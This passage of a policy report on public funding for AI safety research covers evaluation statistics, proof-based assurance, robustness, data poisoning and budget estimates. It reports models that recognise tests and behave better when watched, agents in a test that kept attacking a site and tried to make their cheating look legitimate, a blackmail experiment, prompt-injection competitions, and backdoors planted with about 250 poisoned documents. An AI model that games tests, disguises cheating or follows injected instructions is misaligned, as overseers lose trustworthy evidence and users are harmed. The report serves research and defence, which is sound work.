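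The last challenge is to design evaluations that predict how an agent will behave in use. DARPA wants testers to disrupt the agent's surroundings and see how it reacts, because fixed sets of tasks have been poor predictors. Realistic tests are harder to repeat and compare, and they can cause damage, as OpenAI's did. These evaluations also lack a track record. To build one, researchers have to predict from test results how often an agent will fail in use, then count the failures. AI Forge projects last only 12 months, which leaves little time to observe agents in use.

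### How many clean trials are enough

Serious failures may be so rare that a long series of successful tests proves little. If an agent fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. For small *p*, the chance is close to e^(−*pn*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so that value is about 3/*n*. The earlier figure of 300 sound models for a 1% false-alarm rate comes from the same formula.

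| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so testers would need about 47,000 trials to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Even that rate may be too high. If agents in 500 hospitals each placed 200 orders a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean an average of ten bad orders a day.

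Testers can sometimes run fewer trials by testing only the dangerous cases. Suppose only one order in 100 involves a dangerous drug and no other failure would be serious. A failure rate of 1 in 100 on those orders is then a serious failure rate of 1 in 10,000 across all orders, and 300 trials on dangerous drugs without a failure would be enough to support it. This works only if the testers have correctly identified which orders are dangerous.

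Independent trials are harder to achieve than the formula suggests. Running 300 scenarios 100 times each gives 30,000 trials, but the repetitions won't reveal a weakness that none of the scenarios tests. Test conditions also have to match the conditions of use. OpenAI found a hundredfold difference between set-ups, so a model that fails less than once in 10,000 trials in one set-up might fail once in 100 in another.

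### Models that recognise tests

A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave differently in use, so even clean trials under realistic conditions can mislead. Suppose it detects 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 10% show how it would behave in use, so 30,000 clean trials include only 3,000 informative ones, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. In general, if the model detects a share *q* of the tests, the bound after *n* clean trials is 3/(*n*(1 − *q*)). If it detects all of them, more trials provide no evidence about its behaviour in use.

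Anthropic's blackmail experiment suggests that this matters in practice, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse once researchers suppressed signs that it had recognised the test.

Knowing about a test can also make a model behave worse. In July some agents already had the answers they needed, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read about the test's scoring and believed they also had to make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found its answer. Testers therefore can't assume that a model behaves better when tested and apply a standard correction. A funder could require teams to estimate how well a model distinguishes tests from real work and to report how much their conclusions depend on that estimate.

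### CLARA and the case for proof

A mathematical proof avoids both problems, because it covers rare cases as well as common ones and holds whether or not the model recognises a test. In February 2026 DARPA invited proposals for CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), a programme that aims to build provable assurance into AI systems. Companies usually attach logical checking tools to a language model from outside, which DARPA's *CLARA* (2026) describes as a limited way to provide safeguards.

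DARPA wants to build logic into the learning and the decisions themselves. In the hospital, a neural network might read the ward's request while logical rules work out the order and produce a proof of each conclusion. DARPA wants to revive logic programming, the basis of Japan's Fifth Generation project, and combine it with machine learning.

*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, by programme manager Grosof (2026), sets demanding targets for a first phase of 15 months and a second of nine. Each system must be fully verifiable, make no more errors than the best existing method, and combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning. Its computing time must not grow exponentially with the amount of knowledge it uses. In the second phase, it must combine at least three kinds of technique and learn from less training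 data than competing methods.

The computing target shows why the approach is appealing but difficult. If a system tracks 600 statements that may each be true or false, a complete table of probabilities has 2^600 entries, a number with more than 180 digits. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, the system needs only 61,440 entries (60 × 2^10). But the groups may not be independent, since one drug shortage can affect the orders of every ward. A prospective applicant asked what happens when nobody knows the structure in advance. DARPA replied in its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that learning the structure is one of the programme's technical challenges, and rejected the idea that this must bring the original problem back.

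Supporters of the approach can point to good results in narrower fields. Grosof cites a pilot he worked on that used logical rules to check banks' compliance with a Federal Reserve regulation. It was about 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual process of the time and raised about one-hundredth as many false alarms. Kathleen Fisher, then at DARPA, called proof-based methods for ordinary software "tried-and-true technology" (Daigle, 2025, *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques*). *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends such proofs for the systems around a model, for example to guarantee that an agent can operate only where it has permission.

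The case against is that a proof applies only to a formal description of the system. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, say that writing the specification and keeping the description faithful to the real system are still unsolved problems. Researchers can replace a hand-written description with a learned model of the world, but somebody then has to check that model against reality (*Reality Is the Final Verifier*, 2026). Even the containment proofs in *Containment Verification* (2026) do not cover timing or hardware, and in one experiment a proof passed every check although the safety condition was empty and nothing was monitoring the running system.

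Probabilities are a further problem. If the neural network is wrongly 95% sure that a shortage is coming, the rules can correctly derive a huge order. Another applicant asked DARPA how likely it would have to be that terrorists were using a school before a system allowed a school bus inside a target area. DARPA answered that systems should provide probabilities and indicate how reliable those probabilities are. That would help, but someone would still have to choose the threshold, because a proof can't determine it.

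CLARA is a fairly cheap way to find out how far the approach can go. DARPA caps each award at $2 million over two years and lets teams try different combinations of methods, so it risks much less than Japan did. Teams may use language models, but they have to pay for computing out of their awards and DARPA gives them no access to companies' models, so most will probably work with small ones. Teams also propose their own applications and may choose easy ones, although independent evaluators check the results. DARPA (2026) planned to start the program on 22 June 2026, so the first phase would end in September 2027. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a Defense Department project that has $7.5 million over five years to combine learning and logic, which gives its researchers more time to work on the underlying theory.

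Even if CLARA meets its targets, researchers will still be far from proving what a large language model will do in every situation. For now, public money for proofs would do more good where people can state the requirement exactly, such as a spending limit that the purchasing agent cannot exceed. It is much harder to specify what counts as understanding what the pharmacist meant, so researchers will have to keep testing whether the agent does.

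## Robustness research: what to fund and how to judge progress

Most robustness research is about protecting a sound agent from outsiders who try to subvert it, whereas containment research allows for the possibility that the agent itself works against its users.

AI systems also fail without any attacker. For example, the hospital's purchasing agent may misread crooked or faint scans of delivery notes. Engineers can collect such scans, train the model on them and count the remaining errors. This count predicts future errors fairly well as long as the scans stay roughly the same.

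Good performance under ordinary conditions says little about how a system will withstand an attacker, who keeps trying until something works. Researchers call an attack adaptive if the attacker designs or adjusts it after studying the defence. A funder who receives a proposal for "robust AI" should therefore ask which kind of robustness the team will test.

### Why defences pass tests and then fail

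Researchers often test a defence for language models against a fixed set of attacks that worked on earlier models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Two of the defences tried to keep the model focused on the user's request, by marking the trusted text or by repeating the request. Standard attacks got past them as little as 1% of the time, and adapted attacks more than 95%.

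Because developers can see the fixed attacks, they can keep adjusting a defence until those attacks fail. The defence may then detect the wording of known attacks without correcting the underlying weakness.

Researchers had already learned this from image classifiers, where simple variations on known attacks regularly broke published defences. Nasr and colleagues think that language-model defences are now tested less well than image-classifier defences were ten years ago. Part of the reason is that strong tests cost more for language models. Cheap programs attack image classifiers better than people can, so any laboratory can run a strong test. Such programs are slow and unreliable against language models. Skilled people often do better, but they are expensive to hire.

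Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much it would cost to break. A defence that raises the cost of an attack from $10 to $10,000 might still protect a hospital from a dishonest bandage supplier, but it would be little use against a hostile state.

CAISI, America's testing centre, found a similar gap when it attacked an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack took over the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model on some tasks, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best of these succeeded in 81% of cases.

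When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate on five harmful tasks rose from 57% to 80%. If every case had a 57% chance of success on each independent try, at least one of 25 tries would almost always succeed, so the agent must have resisted nearly every time in some cases. The average hides these differences, which matter if the agent resists sending a harmless e-mail but readily runs a malicious program.

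### What a guarantee looks like

Researchers can sometimes prove that no attack below a certain size will succeed, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) did for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to identify pills from photographs. A computer stores each photograph as a list of pixel brightnesses on a scale from 0 to 1. With randomized smoothing, the system makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. An attacker who alters the photograph slightly also shifts the noisy copies slightly, but the noise is much larger than the alteration and tends to mask it.

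The answer cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than the certified radius *R*:

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- *R* is a distance. To measure an alteration, square the change to each number in the photograph, add up the squares and take the square root.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- pA is a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, say "warfarin".
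- pB is an upper limit on the probability of any other label, say "aspirin".
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For example, 99% of the curve lies below 2.326 standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

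To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues looked for the classifier easiest to fool among all those that fit the two probabilities. With two labels, this classifier separates them with a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of size *d* lowers its probability of "warfarin" from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − *d*/σ), and no other classifier that fits the probabilities does worse. A change of 0.5 lowers the probability from 99% to about 91%. At 1.16 it reaches 50%, and beyond that the answer can flip.

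Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the system has to estimate it from a sample. By the 3/*n* rule used for control tests, if 300 noisy copies are all classified as "warfarin", we can be 95% confident that pA is at least 0.99. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong and requires hundreds of classifications.

It also covers only faint alterations. A change of size 1.0 could turn one pixel from black to white or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255, but a sticker over half the pill would be far larger. More noise extends the radius but makes the photographs harder to classify, as Cohen and colleagues found on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs:

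| Certified radius | Noise σ | Correct on unaltered photographs | Correct, with the answer certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The theorem guarantees that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If the classifier consistently mistakes aspirin for warfarin, the formula certifies that wrong answer as stable.

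Such guarantees do not easily extend to language models that use tools, mainly because text has no suitable measure of distance. Adding "not" to an order is a tiny edit that reverses its meaning, but a supplier can rewrite a whole catalogue page without changing what the hospital should buy. An attacker who hides instructions in that page can also add any amount of text. An image classifier chooses one label from a fixed list, while an agent takes a series of actions, and each action can bring in more text that the attacker controls.

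*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that researchers have extended smoothing to other sets of numerical changes, and it also describes negative results for the method. For an agent, somebody would still have to define which changes an attacker may make.

### What DARPA's GARD programme left behind

DARPA had already tried to get beyond narrow defences with its 48-month GARD programme, set out in the call for proposals *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019). Researchers were to explain why machine-learning systems are vulnerable, build defences against broad classes of attack, and test those defences in realistic scenarios with images, audio and video.

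DARPA barred any organisation that built defences from also running the evaluation. This was a good rule because developers benefit from an easy test. DARPA also used only published attacks, including those that appeared during the programme, and did not let teams develop new ones. It may have wanted to avoid paying for new ways to deceive AI systems, but real attackers can develop their own.

The programme's most useful results were probably its public tools, which DARPA's *GARD* lists. Armory is a testbed for running the same attacks on different defences. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which other researchers started and GARD improved, is a software library of attacks and defences. APRICOT is a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors. Google researchers contributed a set of deliberately broken defences for people to practise finding faults in. Developers clearly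 needed this practice, since DARPA (2021) reported that they often expected a defence to work against many attacks and then saw it fail after minor changes.

As GARD was ending, DARPA's Matt Turek said the programme had built state-of-the-art defences and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. The defences may well have been state of the art, but that is a modest achievement in a field where most defences fail.

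A year later, DARPA acknowledged that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the system. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), programme manager Nathaniel Bastian said nobody had a well-developed way to test AI systems already in military use. The agency therefore started SABER, a 24-month programme to build an attack team that would test autonomous ground and air vehicles. GARD's larger aim of a general defence against deception also remains unmet. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 were for language models, a newer target than most of GARD's. The developers of those defences had made the same mistake of testing against known attacks.

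### How few poisoned documents are enough

AI Forge sets five challenges in robustness. They concern compromised training data, adaptive attackers, groups of agents, systems that keep learning, and credible benchmarks.

Training data is vulnerable because companies collect much of it from public websites, which outsiders can edit. An attacker could plant documents that give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when its input contains a certain trigger phrase. Ordinary tests will miss a backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger.

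Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise.

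The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. An attacker who needed 0.1%, as one earlier study assumed, would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the later stage of training in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

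This is strong evidence against relying on the size of a dataset for protection, but it does not show that 250 web pages could sabotage a commercial model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and an attacker might need more documents to make an agent place harmful orders. The largest model was also small by commercial standards. Above all, Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that companies do afterwards. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. A public programme could fund the missing test on larger models and more harmful behaviours.

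One advantage for the defender, as Souly and colleagues point out, is that the attacker has to choose his documents first, and the company can then inspect both the data and the finished model. A filter that removed 90% of the poisoned documents would force the attacker to plant 2,500 instead of 250. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee that internet-scale data is clean. It therefore also wants ways to limit how much any suspect data can influence a model, and tests that can detect a backdoor even if nobody finds the documents that caused it.

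### A public test of AI agents

An attacker without access to the training data can still put instructions where an agent will read them, like the white text in the supplier's catalogue. CAISI attributes this weakness to the design of current agents, which generally combine the developer's instructions and outside text into one input. The model cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest of that input.

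The best recent evidence comes from a public competition that the company Gray Swan ran with the British and American testing institutes and several AI companies. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models from 2025. The 41 scenarios included agents that used tools such as e-mail, wrote software or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply.

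All 13 models failed at least some of the time. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Dziemian and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between robustness and scores on a science test was weak and could easily be due to chance.

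The 0.5% rate counts every attempt, including early drafts. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker's real chances would depend heavily on the task, since in nearly two-thirds of the scenarios every attack on Claude Opus 4.5 failed.

The attackers also had an easier job than usual, because the organisers let them read the agent's conversation so far and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, although a more skilled group could have done better under the same rules. They did not study attackers who adapt over several turns with the same agent. Several companies whose models were tested also sponsored the competition and supplied co-authors, but the organisers hid the models'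 names from participants, which made it harder to favour one.

The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A hospital therefore cannot assume it is safe just because its supplier's model is unusual.

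An earlier, larger competition did not require attackers to hide what they had done. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that they collected 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. They built a test from the successful attempts, and nearly every agent they tried failed it.

Newer models may be more robust. In the 2026 retest, 16% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the participants had no chance to adapt their attacks to Gemini 3 Pro, so the comparison probably overstates its robustness. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designing agents so that untrusted text cannot determine which actions they take. That approach deserves public money because it could protect the hospital even when an attack fools the model.

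### Defending agents that interact and learn

In its challenge on adaptive attackers, DARPA asks for defences that notice when someone is probing a system and respond while the system is running. The attacker may be another AI system that makes thousands of attempts a second. DARPA realistically aims to make attacks harder, not to stop every one. Honest use can look like probing, since a busy ward may also send the purchasing agent a dozen slightly different requests in an hour. Researchers should therefore report how often a defence obstructs honest users.

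In a group of agents, one that an attacker controls can also mislead the others. The hospital's stock agent, for example, could send false shortage reports to its purchasing agent. Computer scientists have long had methods for reaching agreement in a group when some members, typically fewer than a third, are faulty. But those methods help only if most members stay sound, and if all the agents run the same model, one successful attack may work on every one of them. The competition's results suggest that using different models would give only partial protection. DARPA wants groups that an attacker cannot manipulate into causing a catastrophe. A more testable goal would be to measure how much damage attackers can do when they control one agent in ten, then three in ten.

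The challenge on continual learning concerns systems that update themselves from new data while in use. The hospital's agent might learn from each week's orders that demand for antivirals rises in winter. A supplier could exploit this by gradually sending misleading messages that make his product look scarce. DARPA wants methods that distinguish a real change in conditions from deliberate manipulation, and ways to remove what a system learned from bad data without retraining it from scratch. Both are hard because a patient attacker can make his messages resemble those sent in an ordinary winter, and because the defender has much less chance to inspect the data before the model learns from it.

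DARPA holds that the benefits of continual learning outweigh these risks, because periodic retraining may be too slow in a war. A hospital could often wait a month for an update that engineers have checked, so a civilian agency such as NSF could reasonably give this challenge less money than the others.

### What public money can add

A programme should address the remaining challenge, credible benchmarks, early because the results of the other four challenges depend on it. DARPA wants common measures of performance under adaptive attack so that officials could use them to decide whether to approve a system.

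Independent attack teams are the most obvious thing to fund. Companies already pay for some of this work, and Nasr's team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A publicly funded team adds most when it tests a defence whose owner would rather not know the result, or would keep it private. Prizes in the 2026 competition totalled only $40,000, though that excludes staff and the cost of running the models. A programme could keep GARD's separation between defenders and evaluators while letting the evaluators invent new attacks and report them privately before publishing.

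An attack team can also fail because it lacks skill. A few skilled people disproportionately influenced the 2026 results, and four individuals each contributed an entire family of attacks that worked across several scenarios. An agency could test a team by including a defence the agency already knows is broken, much as GARD used broken defences for training. If the team doesn't break that defence, its failure to break the others is little evidence that they are robust.

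Test suites need funding for upkeep, work that rarely earns university researchers much credit. CAISI's staff spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tests, and published the improvements. They added tasks such as running an untrusted program and sending out mass phishing e-mails, and the agent often complied. Gray Swan intends to update its test every quarter and has published the test environment and 95 of the successful attacks. The companies that took part get the attacks on their own models and on openly available ones, and the two government institutes get all the data. A public suite would also need a part that the agency keeps secret from companies and replaces regularly, since a company could otherwise train its models to resist the known examples.

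CAISI could turn this research into standards. It helped design the analysis of the 2026 competition and, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, will use the data to improve its own measurements. NIST (2026) describes a CAISI system that searches for attacks automatically and measures how much effort it needs to exploit each model. Effort is a better basis for a standard than a success rate on a fixed list of attacks. Manufacturers rate safes the same way, by how many minutes an expert with tools needs to open them. But an automatic search may miss attacks that a person would find, so CAISI would have to compare its scores with the results of human teams.

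By March 2026 CAISI had drafted general guidelines for evaluating AI and was planning more on the security of agents. But a measurement can become a standard only if others can examine and repeat it, and the Associated Press reported in November that the centre no longer publishes its research. If that continues, funding for measurement will achieve much less.

A milestone for a defence could measure both how much effort an attack takes and how useful the protected agent remains. For example, a plan might require that independent teams who know how the defence works need at least ten times as long to hijack a protected agent as an unprotected one. The protected agent should still complete 95% of the legitimate tasks the unprotected one can, and the teams should report results separately for the most harmful actions. These thresholds are illustrative, and a hospital might need stricter ones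 for actions involving opioids than for those involving bandages. The agency should hold back part of the payment until a different team repeats the test six months later with any new attacks that have appeared.

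## Estimating the money, people and computing power required

A plan that includes independent attack teams, collections of flawed models and long series of agent trials needs an estimate of their cost. Nobody publishes the current funding for interpretability, control and robustness, the obvious starting point for that estimate.

### What the federal table counts

NITRD (2026) compiles federal agencies' spending on AI research and publishes separate figures for research mainly about AI and for the share of other computing research that also advances AI.

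| | Fiscal 2024, actual | Fiscal 2025, estimated | Fiscal 2026, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mainly about AI | $2,237 million | $2,357 million | $1,834 million |
| AI within other computing research | $1,674 million | $1,834 million | $989 million |
| Total | $3,911 million | $4,191 million | $2,823 million |

Medical research accounts for more than half of the 2025 figure in the second row. Interpretability and controllability appear only in the description of one of six AI focus areas, which also includes protection against AI-driven cyber-attacks. NITRD does not give a funding figure for any of the six.

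The three areas may also be split across both rows. Under NITRD's rules, security problems unique to AI belong in the first row, while broad questions about how people and machines interact belong in the second. An agency could therefore report research on tricking a hospital's purchasing agent in the first row and research on whether pharmacists understand the agent's explanations in the second.

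The table's $4.2 billion for 2025 includes the Pentagon and DARPA. Without them, the total is about $3.3 billion, which matches an older NITRD figure for that year. The older figure was a request and left out defence.

The 2026 column is also a request, and Congress largely preserved research funding that year, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Even the request is hard to interpret. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that the President wanted Congress to keep NSF's AI funding at current levels, but in the federal table, funding for NSF research mainly about AI falls by 25%, and funding for its AI work within other subjects falls by 69%. Officials may have used a narrower definition of AI.

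### What foundations and companies spend

Private funders' totals have the same problem. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, committed $351 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's total for that year at $409 million, which matches the combined total of two of Coefficient Giving's funds. Both figures could be right, because the funds and the three categories cover different grants.

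The funding in Manifund's list of funders adds up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion or so for 2026. Coefficient accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total and the OpenAI Foundation for $250 million. Manifund warns that many of the numbers are best guesses and that some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. Adding the funding that recipients announce would make the double counting worse. For example, the research organisation FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in 2025 from backers including Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)), and both are already on Manifund's list.

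These sums include subjects outside the three areas, such as AI policy and protection against biological threats. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* uses a narrower count that includes only research on reducing the risks of advanced AI, such as human extinction. The White House would classify research on stopping attackers from fooling a pill classifier as robustness, but that count would probably exclude it.

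None of the counts covers what AI companies spend on their own safety research, which may be the largest amount of all. Delaney and his co-authors counted the companies' papers, which shows what subjects they publish on but not what the work cost. Companies would also struggle to produce an accurate figure, because some safety research also improves their products.

### A budget built from projects

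An agency can avoid these arguments by pricing the work it wants. AI Forge capped its first awards at $1.5 million for 12 months, including overhead but not computing. Funding two projects on each of its 15 challenges would cost up to $45 million a year. The number of projects is assumed, so this estimate and those that follow are illustrations.

Many projects may need less than the cap. Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million for interpretability projects on deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State University's *Event Recap*. At those prices, 30 projects would cost $9 million to $30 million. Specialist organisations can cost far more. Manifund reports that Coefficient is giving Redwood Research, known for its work on control, more than $70 million over two years, which is over three-quarters of the yearly cost of all 30 university projects at the cap.

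The length of projects also affects the yearly cost. If the agency starts 30 projects every year and each lasts three years instead of one, 90 will be running from the third year, at a cost of $135 million a year. Three years is more realistic for training a doctoral student. One-year awards look cheaper partly because the university has to find the rest of the student's funding.

### What the computing would cost

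AI Forge set no fixed limit on computing per project, so its managers will have to judge each request. The estimates assume that renting an H200, a powerful AI chip, costs $3 an hour. Prices vary between suppliers, and the estimates for chips rise or fall in proportion to the price.

Studying open models is fairly cheap. Eight chips should be enough for a team that trains probes and sparse autoencoders on models of moderate size, and running them all year would cost about $210,000 (8 chips × 8,760 hours × $3 per chip-hour).

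A team that studies frontier models through a provider pays for use, which does not include access to the models' internals. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) estimates that running an agent on Claude Opus 4.8 costs roughly $4 an hour. Testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If each trial lasted an hour, this would cost $120,000, and supporting a rate below 1 in 100,000 would cost $1.2 million. Agents that spend less of the hour waiting for other programs would cost more.

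Training models for experiments is the most variable cost. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* calculations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 13 billion parameters, as large as the largest in the data-poisoning experiments, would need about 2 × 10²² calculations to train on 260 billion tokens. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, that takes about 14,000 chip-hours and costs $42,000 at $3 per chip-hour. Ten such models would cost $420,000. A model ten times larger normally needs about ten times as much text, so training it would cost 100 times as much as training one 13-billion-parameter model, or $4.2 million.

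In the table, a third of the projects study open models, a third study frontier models through a provider, and a third train models. "Small" means each training project produces ten 13-billion-parameter models, and "large" means it produces one 130-billion-parameter model.

| Projects | Running at once | Staff and overhead | Computing | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per challenge, small models | 15 | $22.5m | $4m | $26m |
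| Two per challenge, small models | 30 | $45m | $7.5m | $53m |
| Two per challenge, large models | 30 | $45m | $46m | $91m |
| Two new ones per challenge each year, lasting three years, small models | 90 | $135m | $23m | $158m |
| The same, large models | 90 | $135m | $137m | $272m |

Training large models instead of small ones raises the total cost by about 70%, so an agency should ask teams that propose large models why they couldn't answer their research question with a small one. Sharing one large model between several teams could save millions.

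The table leaves out independent attack teams, shared tests and the agency's own staff. Even so, $53 million is only 1.3% of the estimated federal total for AI research in 2025, and $272 million is 6.5%. For a rough comparison, experts in the IAPS survey were asked what $10 million over two years could achieve in each research area. Spending the same amount on each of the 15 challenges would cost $75 million a year.

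### The National AI Research Resource

The government already gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and AI models through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF leads. The programme has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students across all 50 states, Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico, according to the Wilson Center. Thirteen federal agencies and 28 private contributors have supplied resources.

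NAIRR has reached many teams, but the number of teams shows little about how much computing each one received. A few hours on one chip may be enough for a class exercise but useless for training a model. The figures also don't show how many teams worked on interpretability, control or robustness. An agency could use NAIRR for the many projects that need modest computing and pay separately for the few that train large models.

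The Action Plan also proposed spot and forward markets for computing. A university could buy capacity for immediate use on a spot market, or fix the price of next year's capacity on a forward market. Both could help academics who cannot afford the long contracts that cloud companies often want. The Wilson Center found that the government had created neither market by August 2026.

### How many researchers there are

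The equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. That is growth of about 26% a year. If this exponential growth continued, the field would have about 1,200 people in 2028, but if it kept adding 100 people a year, it would have 900. One reader of the analysis doubted that exponential growth fits the data. Another objected that the count included Google DeepMind but not other leading companies with safety teams.

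The analysis counts staff at organisations, so it may miss a professor who studies attacks on image classifiers in an ordinary computer science department. It also doesn't separate the three areas. The number of people who could do the research is probably larger than 600, though many of them would need time to learn the subject.

This estimate assumes that a researcher costs an average of $250,000 a year, including overhead. That figure is invented, for a mix of professors, postdoctoral researchers and students. At that rate, a $1.5 million project pays for six people. Thirty projects would need 180 people, or 30% of the 2025 field, and ninety would need 540, or 90%. The agency would have to train many new researchers so that it didn't just draw people from other safety projects.

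Universities have to compete with companies for these people. Anthropic paid the researchers in Chen and colleagues' study $150 an hour, or $300,000 for a 2,000-hour year. At that rate, $1.5 million would pay five researchers for a year and leave nothing for overhead. Universities can afford larger teams because doctoral students earn much less, but companies can hire the best students when they graduate.

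Retraining people from neighbouring fields is quicker than starting with students. The 28 researchers in the Anthropic study counted as experienced because they had at least a year of technical AI safety work and a relevant paper, and they averaged only 2.5 years in the field. Someone who already knows machine learning can therefore become useful fairly soon, but a field this young has few people who have supervised a long project from start to finish.

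Sudden growth makes that shortage worse. If the field grows by 26% in a year and nobody leaves, about a fifth of its members will have less than a year's experience. If it doubles in a year, half will, and they will compete for the same supervisors and reviewers.

Rapid growth can also strain funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main grant round in 2026 recommended $63 million, more than twice the top of its estimate. Manifund reports that the head of the organisation that runs the fund's process acknowledged "confusion and uncertainty" and delays, although disputes over the process may have caused more of the trouble than the size of the round did. A steady increase over several years is safer than one large appropriation, because researchers who train during a boom need grants after it ends.

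### AI systems as safety researchers

A shortage of people would matter less if AI systems could do some of the research. In August 2026 Chen and colleagues tested this by asking agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and obedience to hidden instructions. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, searching the literature, proposing training methods and sharing their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one H200 GPU.

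For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the remaining room for improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

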